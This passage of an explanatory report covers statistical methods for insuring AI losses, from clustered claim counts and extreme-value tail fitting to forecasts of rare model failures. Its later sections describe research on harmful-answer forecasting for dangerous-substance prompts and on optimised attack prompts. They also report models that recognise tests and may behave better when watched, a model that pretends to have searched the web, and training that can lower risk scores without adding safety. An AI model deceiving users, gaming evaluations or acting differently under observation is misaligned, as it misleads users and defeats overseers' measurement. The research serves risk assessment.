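The last row uses the index's own rates for both columns. Each unit of use becomes much safer, but total incidents still nearly double every year, so the limit is about the same as in the second row. An insurer told only that AI was 80 percent safer per use might wrongly expect fewer claims.

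The index also doesn't measure the sizes of losses. Most of the incidents in it are small, and a chatbot that makes fewer everyday mistakes is not necessarily less likely to cause a billion-dollar loss. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing, so it would be unsafe for the insurer to apply the 56 percent fall to catastrophes.

A new version of a system can also change its risk. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a system needs after an update, given the evidence from the old version. In their example, a self-driving car has completed the 69 million miles it needed, and its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. An insurer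 faces the same question whenever a provider replaces the model behind the agents that the insurer's clients use.

### Losses that arrive in clusters

In a Poisson model the variance of the yearly count equals its mean, but real counts often vary more. Suppose the invented insurer's 30 losses fell as 6, 14, 2, 6 and 2 over the five years. The mean is 6 but the variance is 24, and a Poisson process with a constant rate would produce counts at least this uneven about three times in 1,000.

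The usual replacement is the negative binomial distribution. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013) describes it as a Poisson distribution whose rate follows a gamma distribution. Its variance is μ(1 + φμ), where μ is the mean and φ measures the variation beyond the Poisson's, so φ = 0 gives the Poisson. The insurer's variance of 24 corresponds to φ = 0.5. Both models in the next table have a mean of six losses a year.

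| Losses in a year | Poisson | Negative binomial, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 6.3% |
| 10 or more | 8% | 20% |
| 20 or more | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 53 |

The expected count stays the same, so the average cost does too, but very bad years become much more common. *Modeling frequency distribution above a priority in presence of IBNR* (2024), a paper on large insurance claims that arrive late, shows a milder case with simulated data. Switching to the negative binomial left next year's expected count at 30.2 and raised the variance from 30.2 to 38.8.

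Earlier in this section, a gamma distribution also described the insurer's uncertainty about λ, and averaging Poisson counts over that distribution again gives a negative binomial. More years of records would narrow the insurer's uncertainty about a fixed rate, but they would not remove the extra variation if the rate really changes from year to year.

Clustering also makes quiet years weaker evidence of a low rate, because events that bunch together leave more years empty at the same average rate. After four quiet years, the upper limit rises from 0.75 to 0.91 with φ = 0.5 and to 1.7 with φ = 2.

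Five yearly counts are too few to estimate φ well, and may not even show whether there is clustering. If the same five counts had arrived in the order 2, 2, 6, 6 and 14, growing use would explain them better than clustering, and the forecast for next year would be well above 14 instead of 6. For monthly deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues used a φ of 1.5, which at three incidents a month gives a variance of 16.5, compared with 3 under a Poisson model. They found the same overall pattern with values from 0.5 to 2, but an insurer's estimate of a bad year would depend on φ. Forecasts of how often AI incidents will happen are rare. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent and mostly concerned with causes.

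Insurers of cyberattacks have studied clustering for longer and model it in two ways. In the first, a shared factor raises the rate for many clients at once. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) gives the example of someone discovering a flaw in widely used software. A fault in a widely used AI model would be a common-cause event of this kind. In the second, one event makes others more likely, as when an attack spreads or inspires imitators. The standard model for this is the Hawkes process, in which the rate at time t is a base rate plus a contribution from each past event that fades with time:

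λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ φ(t − Tₙ)

Tₙ is the time of the nth past event, and φ here is a function that describes how the contribution fades, not the number in the negative binomial. The area under φ, written m, is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. The long-run average rate is λ₀/(1 − m), and over long periods the variance of the number of events is 1/(1 − m)² times that of a Poisson process with the same average.

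Separating the two causes is difficult. In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) fitted a plain Hawkes model to the 2021 attacks in a public list of cyberattacks and got m = 0.61. When they added the publication dates of software flaws as an outside influence, m fell to 0.36. Much of what had looked like contagion was a response to newly published flaws. Both models implied about 6.9 attacks a day.

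For the invented insurer with six losses a year, the variance would be about 39 if m is 0.61 and about 15 if m is 0.36, assuming follow-on losses arrive quickly. A Poisson model gives a variance of 6. Boumezoued and colleagues conclude that including the software flaws makes little difference to premiums, which depend mainly on the average, but lowers the reserves an insurer needs for bad years. Assuming no clustering at all would instead make the reserves too low. *An expansion formula for Hawkes processes and application to cyber-insurance derivatives* (2021) warns that a Poisson model may understate cyber risk.

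## Fitting the largest losses and extrapolating beyond them

The frequency model predicts that the invented insurer will have about six losses a year above $1 million. The chance that one of them passes $1 billion depends on the severity distribution far beyond the insurer's largest recorded loss, where the insurer has so far assumed a power law. The peaks-over-threshold method is more general. The modeller sets a high threshold, ignores every loss below it, and fits a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed the threshold.

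### The generalized Pareto distribution

The method relies on a theorem that Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. As the threshold rises, the excesses from almost any common distribution come to follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that a loss exceeds the threshold by more than x is then approximately

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

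The scale σ is an amount of money that reflects the size of a typical excess. If the shape ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with an alpha of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), which is a thin tail. If ξ is negative, losses have a fixed maximum.

The power law the insurer has used until now is the special case in which the scale equals ξ times the threshold. For an alpha of 1.5, ξ is 0.67 and the scale must be $0.67 million. Raising the scale to $1 million while keeping the same shape increases the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion from 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 2,900.

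Raising the threshold leaves the shape ξ unchanged and increases the scale by ξ times the increase in the threshold. With a ξ of 0.8, a scale of $1 million at a threshold of $1 million becomes $4.2 million at a threshold of $5 million. A curve that fits above one threshold should therefore fit above every higher one with the same ξ, and modellers use this to test their choice of threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

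A high threshold leaves few losses to fit, while a low one includes ordinary losses, which the theorem doesn't cover and which can distort the extrapolation. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 procedures for making this trade-off and found none that worked best everywhere. They doubt that a correct threshold exists, because in most data the change from ordinary to extreme is gradual.

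The traditional procedures for choosing a threshold are graphical. In one, the modeller plots the average excess over each possible threshold and looks for the point beyond which the plot becomes a straight line, as it should if the generalized Pareto distribution fits. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) points out that this test fails when the mean is infinite, because the true average excess is then infinite too.

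Belzile and Davison applied most of the procedures to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from summers in Padova, Italy, between 1878 and 2016. The procedures that fit the curve by likelihood gave thresholds from 14 to 53 mm and shapes from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall were all between 108 and 125 mm. The estimates agree partly because the record covers 139 summers, so a 100-year storm is within its range. A billion-dollar AI loss is far outside the insurer's record, so a difference in shape changes the estimate much more.

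The insurer has little choice of threshold. It originally set the $1 million threshold to decide which losses to record, and nobody checked whether the tail starts there. Belzile and Davison suggest fitting to at least 20 losses above the threshold, and even a $2 million threshold would leave the insurer with fewer.

### Fitting by likelihood

For any pair of values for ξ and σ, the formula gives the probability density of each recorded excess. Multiplying the 30 densities together gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the modeller chooses the pair that makes it largest. In practice a computer maximises the logarithm:

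log-likelihood = −n ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × [ln(1 + ξx₁/σ) + … + ln(1 + ξxₙ/σ)]

Suppose the scale is $1 million and the insurer wants to compare a shape parameter ξ of 0.5 with one of 1.1. A $20 million loss is 3.2 times as likely under 1.1. A $1.5 million loss is 1.18 times as likely under 0.5, so it takes about seven such losses to offset the evidence from one $20 million loss. The fitted shape therefore depends heavily on the few largest losses, which are also the ones that late reports and duplicate entries affect most.

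The older Hill estimator does not require estimating a scale parameter. It estimates ξ as 1/alpha, where alpha comes from the insurer's formula. Its random error is about ξ/√n, smaller than the likelihood fit's (1 + ξ)/√n, but it is reliable only if the tail is already close to a pure power law at the threshold.

If it isn't, more data will not help. Suppose ξ is 0.5 and the scale is $1 million. With an unlimited number of losses above $1 million, the Hill estimator would converge to 0.77, and an insurer that used it would put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss at about 1 in 1,300, when the true chance was about 1 in 42,000. On the Padova data, procedures based mostly on the Hill estimator gave 100-year rainfalls from 48 to 348 mm, a far wider range than the likelihood fits gave.

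### Three shapes and one record

The table takes a threshold and a scale of $1 million and compares three shapes.

| | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.8 million | $1.9 million | $2.0 million |
| Expected number of the 30 losses above $10 million | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Size exceeded by 1 exceedance in 1,000 | $62 million | $314 million | $1.8 billion |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 710 | 1 in 97 |

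The three shapes barely differ in the first two rows, which cover losses that the insurer can compare with its record. The chance that the record contains exactly two losses above $10 million is 19 percent if ξ is 0.5, 28 percent if it is 0.8 and 19 percent if it is 1.1. In the last row, the estimates for 0.5 and 1.1 differ by a factor of more than 400.

The standard error of the fitted shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n. For an estimate of 0.8 from 30 losses, the standard error is 0.33, which gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.16 to 1.44. All three shapes in the table lie well inside that interval. The next table shows how the interval narrows with more losses.

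| Exceedances | Years needed at six a year | 95% interval for ξ | Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.16 to 1.44 | less than 1 in a trillion to 1 in 26 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1 in 7,100 to 1 in 170 |
| 1,200 | 200 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 320 |

Ten insurers that pooled 30 separate losses each would have the 300 losses in the second row. Even with 1,200 losses, the estimates at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of six. The last column also assumes the scale is exactly $1 million, but a real fit has to estimate it.

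The formula is an approximation for large samples. Belzile and Davison warn that likelihood estimates can be badly biased in small ones, and in their simulations the fits became less accurate once ξ reached 0.5. Chen and Wang list many kinds of financial loss with ξ well above 0.5, although Belzile and Davison say such heavy tails rarely arise in applications, which may be true of rainfall.

An insurer could decline to give a tail figure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, permits VaR and ES only where a defensible loss distribution exists, and otherwise uses stress scenarios and bounds. An interval for ξ from 0.16 to 1.44 would be hard to defend as the basis for a precise figure. Insurers who must quote a price usually add a prior on ξ to rule out its most extreme values.

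### Changing technology

Waiting 200 years for 1,200 losses would work only if the process producing them didn't change over that time, as the theorem assumes. The theorem also describes a limit, so it guarantees a good fit only above a sufficiently high threshold and gives no general way to tell how high that is. Convergence can be very slow. For example, ξ is zero in the limit for normally distributed data, but Belzile and Davison note that fits to realistic amounts of such data give a negative ξ.

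The assumption that losses come from a stable process is weakest for AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. They also find that capability is improving faster than reliability. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. A loss record from 2022 could not show how large the losses from such a model might be.

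The tail could change, for example, if every loss became larger. If the scale doubles to $2 million while ξ stays at 0.8, and the insurer still has six losses a year above $1 million, the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss rises from 1 in 710 to 1 in 300. If ξ is 0.5, doubling the scale quadruples that chance, to about 1 in 10,500. The insurer would need to know next year's scale but can estimate it only from past losses.

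Change over time can also make a thin tail look heavy. Suppose that the excesses within each year have a thin exponential tail, but their average, which sets the scale, varies from year to year. If the reciprocal of that average follows a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the excesses pooled over many years follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, with ξ = 1/*a*. With *a* equal to 1.25, the fitted ξ would approach 0.8, although no single year had a heavy tail. The fit would then describe next year's losses only as an average over possible scales, and a modeller who could predict the scale would do much better.

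Analysts of weather and other changing data split the record by date or let the threshold vary with time. Belzile and Davison point out that models with a varying threshold need a lot of data.

Common-cause events are another problem, because several losses from one faulty model are not independent evidence about the tail. Early users of the method kept only the largest loss from each cluster of related losses. If the 30 losses came from ten common-cause events, this would leave the insurer with ten losses to fit and raise the standard error of ξ from 0.33 to about 0.57.

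### Infinite means

The insurer's interval for ξ includes values above 1, where the mean loss and Expected Shortfall are infinite but VaR is finite. Any real record still has a finite average, but that average keeps rising as the record grows, because occasionally a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

Research on losses often uses models with infinite means. Moscadelli (2004) sorted 47,000 losses from failed processes and systems at 89 banks into eight lines of business and estimated a ξ above 1 for six of them. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, count three of those six estimates as significantly above 1, while Chen and Wang count two. Chen and Wang also cite studies that found a ξ of about 1.4 to 1.7 for cyber losses and for the costs of nuclear accidents.

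*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines what such tails mean for banks that, like the insurer, model losses by frequency and severity. Banks call this procedure the loss distribution approach (LDA). Cirillo and Taleb take from this work the idea that "one loss causes ruin", meaning that a single loss can exceed all of a bank's capital.

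An infinite mean also reverses the usual benefit of spreading risk. Suppose two insurers each face one independent loss above $1 million, drawn from a pure power law, and agree to pay half of each other's loss. If alpha is 2, each insurer's chance of paying more than $10 million falls from 1 percent to 0.62 percent. If alpha is 1, so that the mean is infinite, it rises from 10 percent to 11.5 percent, because paying only half of each loss doesn't offset being exposed to two of them.

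Chen and Wang report a proof that for power laws with an alpha of 1 or less, sharing independent losses makes large payments at least as likely as they would be without sharing. Any insurer that prefers smaller losses would therefore choose not to share. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) extends the argument to a market where insurers can trade losses, and concludes that they would have no reason to share them. If AI losses were this heavy-tailed, a reinsurer would not become safer by spreading them over more clients.

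No loss can be infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the recorded losses better, and that imposing a maximum loss can give varying or misleading answers. The next table shows how the insurer's mean loss, in millions of dollars, changes with the maximum.

| Largest possible loss | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.1 |
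|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| $10 billion | 3.0 | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| $100 billion | 3.0 | 5.7 | 19.7 |
| $1 trillion | 3.0 | 5.8 | 26.4 |
| No maximum | 3.0 | 6.0 | infinite |

Setting a maximum loss does not change the mean when ξ is 0.5 and changes it little when ξ is 0.8. When ξ is 1.1, the mean is finite only if there is a maximum, and its size depends on where the modeller sets that maximum.

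Cirillo and Taleb developed a method for this situation. They start from a bank worth $10 billion. An infinite-mean model allows a loss of $15 billion, but for the bank this is no worse than a loss of $10 billion, since either one destroys it. They therefore treat the bank's value as an upper bound H and stretch the recorded losses y onto a scale without a maximum:

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

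L is the lower end of the tail. For losses much smaller than the upper bound H, the stretched loss z is almost the same as the original loss y. A loss of half of H becomes about 0.7H, and a loss of 90 percent of H becomes about 2.3H. The modeller fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched losses, even if its ξ is above 1, and converts the result back to the original scale. Cirillo and Taleb call the resulting finite mean the shadow mean, because a modeller who ignored the bound would not see it in the data.

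In a test of the method, 1,000 losses were drawn from a power law with an alpha of 0.8, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 100 million. The losses averaged only 3,516, while the method's estimate, the shadow mean, was 5,922, close to the true mean of 5,940. The method worked because it was given the correct maximum. If the true maximum had been 10 million, the true mean would have been about 3,600.

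They also applied the method to Moscadelli's estimates, with an upper bound of 100 billion. For the corporate finance line, halving the bound lowered the 99 percent VaR by less than 0.01 percent and the ES by 13 percent. They conclude that the results are not sensitive to changes in the bound that keep its order of magnitude.

That is reassuring for a bank, which knows roughly what it is worth. An insurer of one company could also use the company's value as the maximum loss, and its own payments stop at the policy limit. For a failure that affects the whole economy, even the order of magnitude of the maximum loss is uncertain. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown.

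### Lognormal or power law

The main alternative to the generalized Pareto distribution for fitting large losses is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution. The lognormal's tail is heavy but eventually falls faster than any power law, and its mean is always finite.

A lognormal distribution for the insurer's excesses, with a median of $0.93 million and a standard deviation of 1.54 on the log scale, matches the generalized Pareto distribution with a ξ of 0.8 at the median and the 90th percentile.

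| | Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.8 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of losses are below | $1.32 million | $1.33 million |
| Median loss | $1.93 million | $1.93 million |
| 1 loss in 10 exceeds | $7.6 million | $7.6 million |
| 1 loss in 30 exceeds | $18.7 million | $16.5 million |
| 1 loss in 1,000 exceeds | $314 million | $108 million |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1 in 710 | 1 in 60,000 |

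No test on 30 losses could tell these two curves apart. They agree almost exactly up to about the largest loss the insurer could expect to have seen, but their estimates of the probability the insurer cares about differ by a factor of 85.

Researchers on bank losses have had this disagreement with far more data. Moscadelli applied peaks over threshold to losses that the Basel Committee collected in 2002, and most of the estimates implied an infinite mean. Dutta and Perry, working with a 2004 collection, preferred the g-and-h distribution, which transforms a normal variable with one parameter for skewness (g) and another for tail weight (h). In the limit, its ξ equals h, and when h is zero it is a shifted lognormal. Their fits gave an h between 0.10 and 0.35, so the mean was finite. The data differ, so the choice of curve may not explain the whole gap.

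Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, show how both results could arise. Excesses from a g-and-h distribution converge to the generalized Pareto distribution extremely slowly. With g at 2 and h at 0.2, which are typical of Dutta and Perry's fits, the best-matching generalized Pareto distribution has a ξ of about 0.83 around the loss that one in 100 exceeds, and 0.57 around the loss that one in a million exceeds. The matching ξ approaches 0.2 only much further out. A modeller who fitted the largest 1 percent of losses would therefore find a very heavy tail and overstate the most extreme losses. But nobody could tell from that fit whether the tail becomes lighter further out.

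### Cyber kittens

Cyber insurers have few catastrophes to which they can fit a loss model. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) tries to make up for this by using smaller events of the same kind. It defines a cyber catastrophe as an event with many victims that costs the economy at least $1 billion, and a cyber kitten as one that costs less.

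Their data are cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The researchers used a language model to identify, from the claim descriptions, which claims belonged to events that hit several organisations. From over 5,000 claims, this produced more than 150 events, including four known catastrophes, such as the 2023 breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. They checked 600 labels by hand and found four errors.

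The study measures the size of an event by its number of victims rather than in money, because insured losses stop at the policy limit and leave out the deductible, and many of the claims were still open. The researchers counted the organisations that filed a claim and gave more weight to claims from years with fewer claims in the data.

Henderson and colleagues then tested whether the weighted counts could come from a power law. The test fits a power law and measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. Next, it draws many artificial datasets from the fitted law and refits each one. The p-value is the share of these datasets with a larger gap than the real data, and by convention a power law is plausible if the p-value is above 0.1. Their p-value was 0.524.

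The fitted exponent of 1.74 describes the probability density. Like Newman's exponent, it is one larger than alpha as used here, so alpha is 0.74. An event with ten times as many victims is therefore about 5.5 times rarer. The corresponding ξ is 1.35, so the mean would be infinite if nothing limited the number of victims.

The p-value doesn't show that a power law is the best description. Henderson and colleagues compared the power law with a lognormal and with a power law that eventually cuts off, using 10,000 random resamples of the events. On average both alternatives fitted slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers kept the pure power law because it has the heaviest tail of the three and they wanted a worst case.

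They extrapolated from each resample and averaged the results:

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average years between events | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 |
| 1,000 times | 906 | 4,486 |

They estimate that MOVEit cost $2 billion, so an event 100 times larger would cost $200 billion, and they expect one about every 206 years. They find this encouraging for insurers, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $200 billion each.

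The 206-year figure understates the risk. Its standard deviation is three times as large, and averaging waiting times gives the most weight to the resamples with the lightest tails. If half the fits gave a wait of 20 years and half gave 1,000, the average wait would be 510 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6 percent, or about 1 in 39. With an alpha of 0.74, scaling up the wait for a MOVEit-sized event gives about 127 years for one 100 times larger.

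The model also fits the historical record poorly. A list of cyber catastrophes since 1998 includes nine that cost at least ten times the $1 billion estimated for MOVEit, while the model implies about one in that time. Henderson and colleagues respond that 82 percent of the total losses on the list came before 2005. If they count CrowdStrike's $1.7 billion as the largest recent loss, only one event since 2005 was ten times larger.

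The conversion from victims to dollars is also uncertain. The four catastrophes rank high by number of victims, but CrowdStrike, the most expensive, ranks third, and the attack on the car-dealer software company CDK Global ranks seventh. Going from 100 times the victims to 100 times the cost assumes that cost grows in proportion to victims, but Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as data breaches get larger. If cost grew as the number of victims to the power 0.7, an event with 100 times as many victims would cost only 25 times as much, or $50 billion. The alpha for money would be 0.74/0.7, or 1.06, and the mean loss would be finite. If cost grew faster than the number of victims, as it might when an outage stops whole supply chains, the tail in money would be heavier than the tail in victims.

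## Substituting data from other risks and from model tests

Henderson and colleagues estimated cyber catastrophes from smaller events of the same kind. AI insurers often have to use less closely related data. They can take a loss distribution from a different risk with better records, or test the AI system and count its failures.

### Adding a heavy tail to old records

Perrier builds a lookalike distribution by starting with the records of the process that AI replaces and mixing in a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

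F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Each F gives the probability that an outcome, such as a delay or a cost, is at most t. F_old comes from old records. F_extreme is a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the generalized Pareto. Experts choose its shape and ε until data on AI failures are available.

Suppose the invented insurer assumes that most of its AI losses behave like ordinary software failures, with a ξ of 0.5, and that a fraction ε have a ξ of 1.1. Both kinds have a scale of $1 million.

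| ε | Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | Chance that 30 losses include no extreme failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 42,000 | 100% |
| 1% | 1 in 7,900 | 74% |
| 2% | 1 in 4,400 | 55% |
| 5% | 1 in 1,900 | 21% |

When ε is 2 percent, extreme failures account for 90 percent of the billion-dollar risk, so the old records help to price everyday losses but have almost no effect on the estimate of that risk. The insurer's own record can't determine ε either. By the rule of three, the insurer would need 150 losses without an extreme failure, or 25 years of data, to rule out an ε of 2 percent. It would also have to recognise extreme failures, which would be hard because the median loss is about $2 million for both kinds of failure, and most extreme failures would therefore be small.

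### A simulated warehouse

Perrier demonstrates the method on an invented logistics company with three steps. The company forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them.

| Step | Without AI | With AI, usually | With AI, rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error (percent) | Normal, standard deviation 15 | Normal, standard deviation 10 | Lognormal, mean 3.74 |
| Picking time | Gamma, mean 10 | Gamma, mean 8 | Pareto |
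| Delivery time | Lognormal, mean 3.1 | Lognormal, mean 2.4 | Weibull |

The rare case has a probability of about 2 percent for both forecasting and picking. The simulation draws one value for each of the three steps, using a copula (a function that links separate distributions) to correlate them, and adds the values.

| | Mean | VaR (5 percent) | ES (worst 5 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
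| AI picking only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI in all three steps | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |

Full automation lowers VaR by 29 percent and raises ES by 25 percent. Perrier interprets this as a trade-off between better average performance and a greater risk of catastrophe.

The totals have no clear meaning, however, because they add a percentage error to two lengths of time. A forecast that is 20 percent too low takes 20 units off the day's total. The spread of the results implies that about a quarter of days without AI have a negative total.

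The "extreme" forecast errors are also typically smaller than ordinary ones. They average 3.74, while errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 have an average size of 8. Only about 5 percent of the extreme errors exceed 10, compared with 32 percent of the ordinary ones.

Both main results follow from the chosen inputs. Reducing the standard deviation of the forecast error from 15 to 10 lowers the error's 95th percentile by 8.2, which is two thirds of the fall in VaR. The forecast failures are too small to explain the rise in ES, and AI picking on its own lowers ES. The rise most likely comes from the delivery failures, for which Perrier gives no parameter values, although a single huge draw from the Pareto distribution could have the same effect. If 2 percent of deliveries fail, a failed delivery would have to take about 70 units instead of 2.4 to produce the reported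 mean.

Perrier also models the scenario as a Markov chain, in which each step moves at random between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure. In this version, VaR rises from 91.44 without AI to 166.60 with full AI. So AI either reduces VaR by almost a third or nearly doubles it, depending on how the modeller describes the same company. Perrier calls the scenario a toy model. It is useful as a template for comparing a process with and without AI, but it provides no evidence about how AI changes risk.

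When real data are scarce, Perrier suggests asking a language model to generate some. The example prompt asks for five forecast errors from a system that is accurate most of the time but "occasionally produces large outliers". The modeller then refits the distribution to the generated errors, or uses them to update a posterior. But the prompt already assumes what the generated errors are supposed to test. A thousand of them would narrow the posterior as much as a thousand real errors, without adding any information about the system.

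### Forecasting rare failures from test prompts

Tests at least produce data about the right system, but testers try only thousands of prompts, while users send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge this gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the peaks-over-threshold method. They applied it to the probability of a harmful answer rather than to financial losses.

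The method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer. This number is informative even if the model never gave that answer during the test.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher.
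4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight line implies that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a p of at least 0.2 percent, one in 100,000 at least 1.7 percent, and one in a million at least 6.5 percent.

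Jones and colleagues generated prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a lognormal fit. Their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, and the lognormal fit did so 72 percent of the time.

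The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but an insurer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be that close. If the average error was calculated over the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

These tests never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real users' prompts would come from a different one. To save computing time, most experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, although it could give the same dangerous instructions in many different words.

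Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The harmful event was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

The forecast's error can be divided into three parts. One is random noise, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Another arises when the tail is curved instead of straight, and can push the forecast in either direction. The third comes from rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the test, and always makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, 0.32 percent of prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of them, while 891 later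 prompts have a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. Fitting a better curve to the tail won't correct this error if the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rare kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They fine-tuned a small language model so that the straight-line forecast would fit it. This cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in a game where users try to extract a password. They warn that a model trained this way may lower its risk score without becoming safer. An insurer would need to check such a model with tests its developer had not used in training.

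### Checking test forecasts against real use

An insurer also needs to know how often ordinary failures happen. OpenAI has forecast these rates before a model's release and compared them with the rates afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

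The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how tools behaved.

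They also compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall. Among the 11 failures whose rate changed by at least half, it was more accurate for 8. An insurer that can't afford a simulation could therefore reuse the previous version's rates for most failures, but it would miss the large changes, which matter most.

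AI models can also usually tell when they are being run on an ordinary test suite. When Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, it classified as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional tests, but only 5.38 percent of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, failure rates from such tests will be too low. Simulated conversations looked about as natural as real ones, so they reduce this problem.

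Simulated conversations do not solve the problem of rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million simulated ones. The chance is about 10 percent. By the rule of three, a million simulated conversations without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to three per million. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations could have 3,000 failures.

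### A premium based on test scores

Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results in place of missing claims data. They propose this formula:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

Severity estimates come from AI incidents where possible and otherwise from similar incidents without AI. They argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Probability estimates come from tests under realistic conditions, and exposure estimates from how much the client uses the system. The next three factors adjust for the system's design, the client's industry and the risk that one fault affects many clients.

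Suppose the invented insurer covers an agent that handles 100,000 customer requests a year. In tests, the agent makes two costly errors per 10,000 requests, each costing $5,000 on average, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. With factors of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.2 and a profit margin of 20 percent, the premium is $247,500. If the tests understated the error rate by a factor of 21, as OpenAI's forecast did for calculator hacking, expected claims would be $2.1 million a year.

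Testing has advantages over industry averages. Trout and colleagues point out that two products built on the same model can fail at very different rates, and that tests measure the current version instead of last year's. But the formula multiplies an average cost by a probability, so it estimates the expected loss, not the tail. To estimate the tail, they rely on red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. They claim that red teaming "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution", and that a system which never leaks customer data under sustained attack has a shorter tail.

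### What an unsuccessful attack shows

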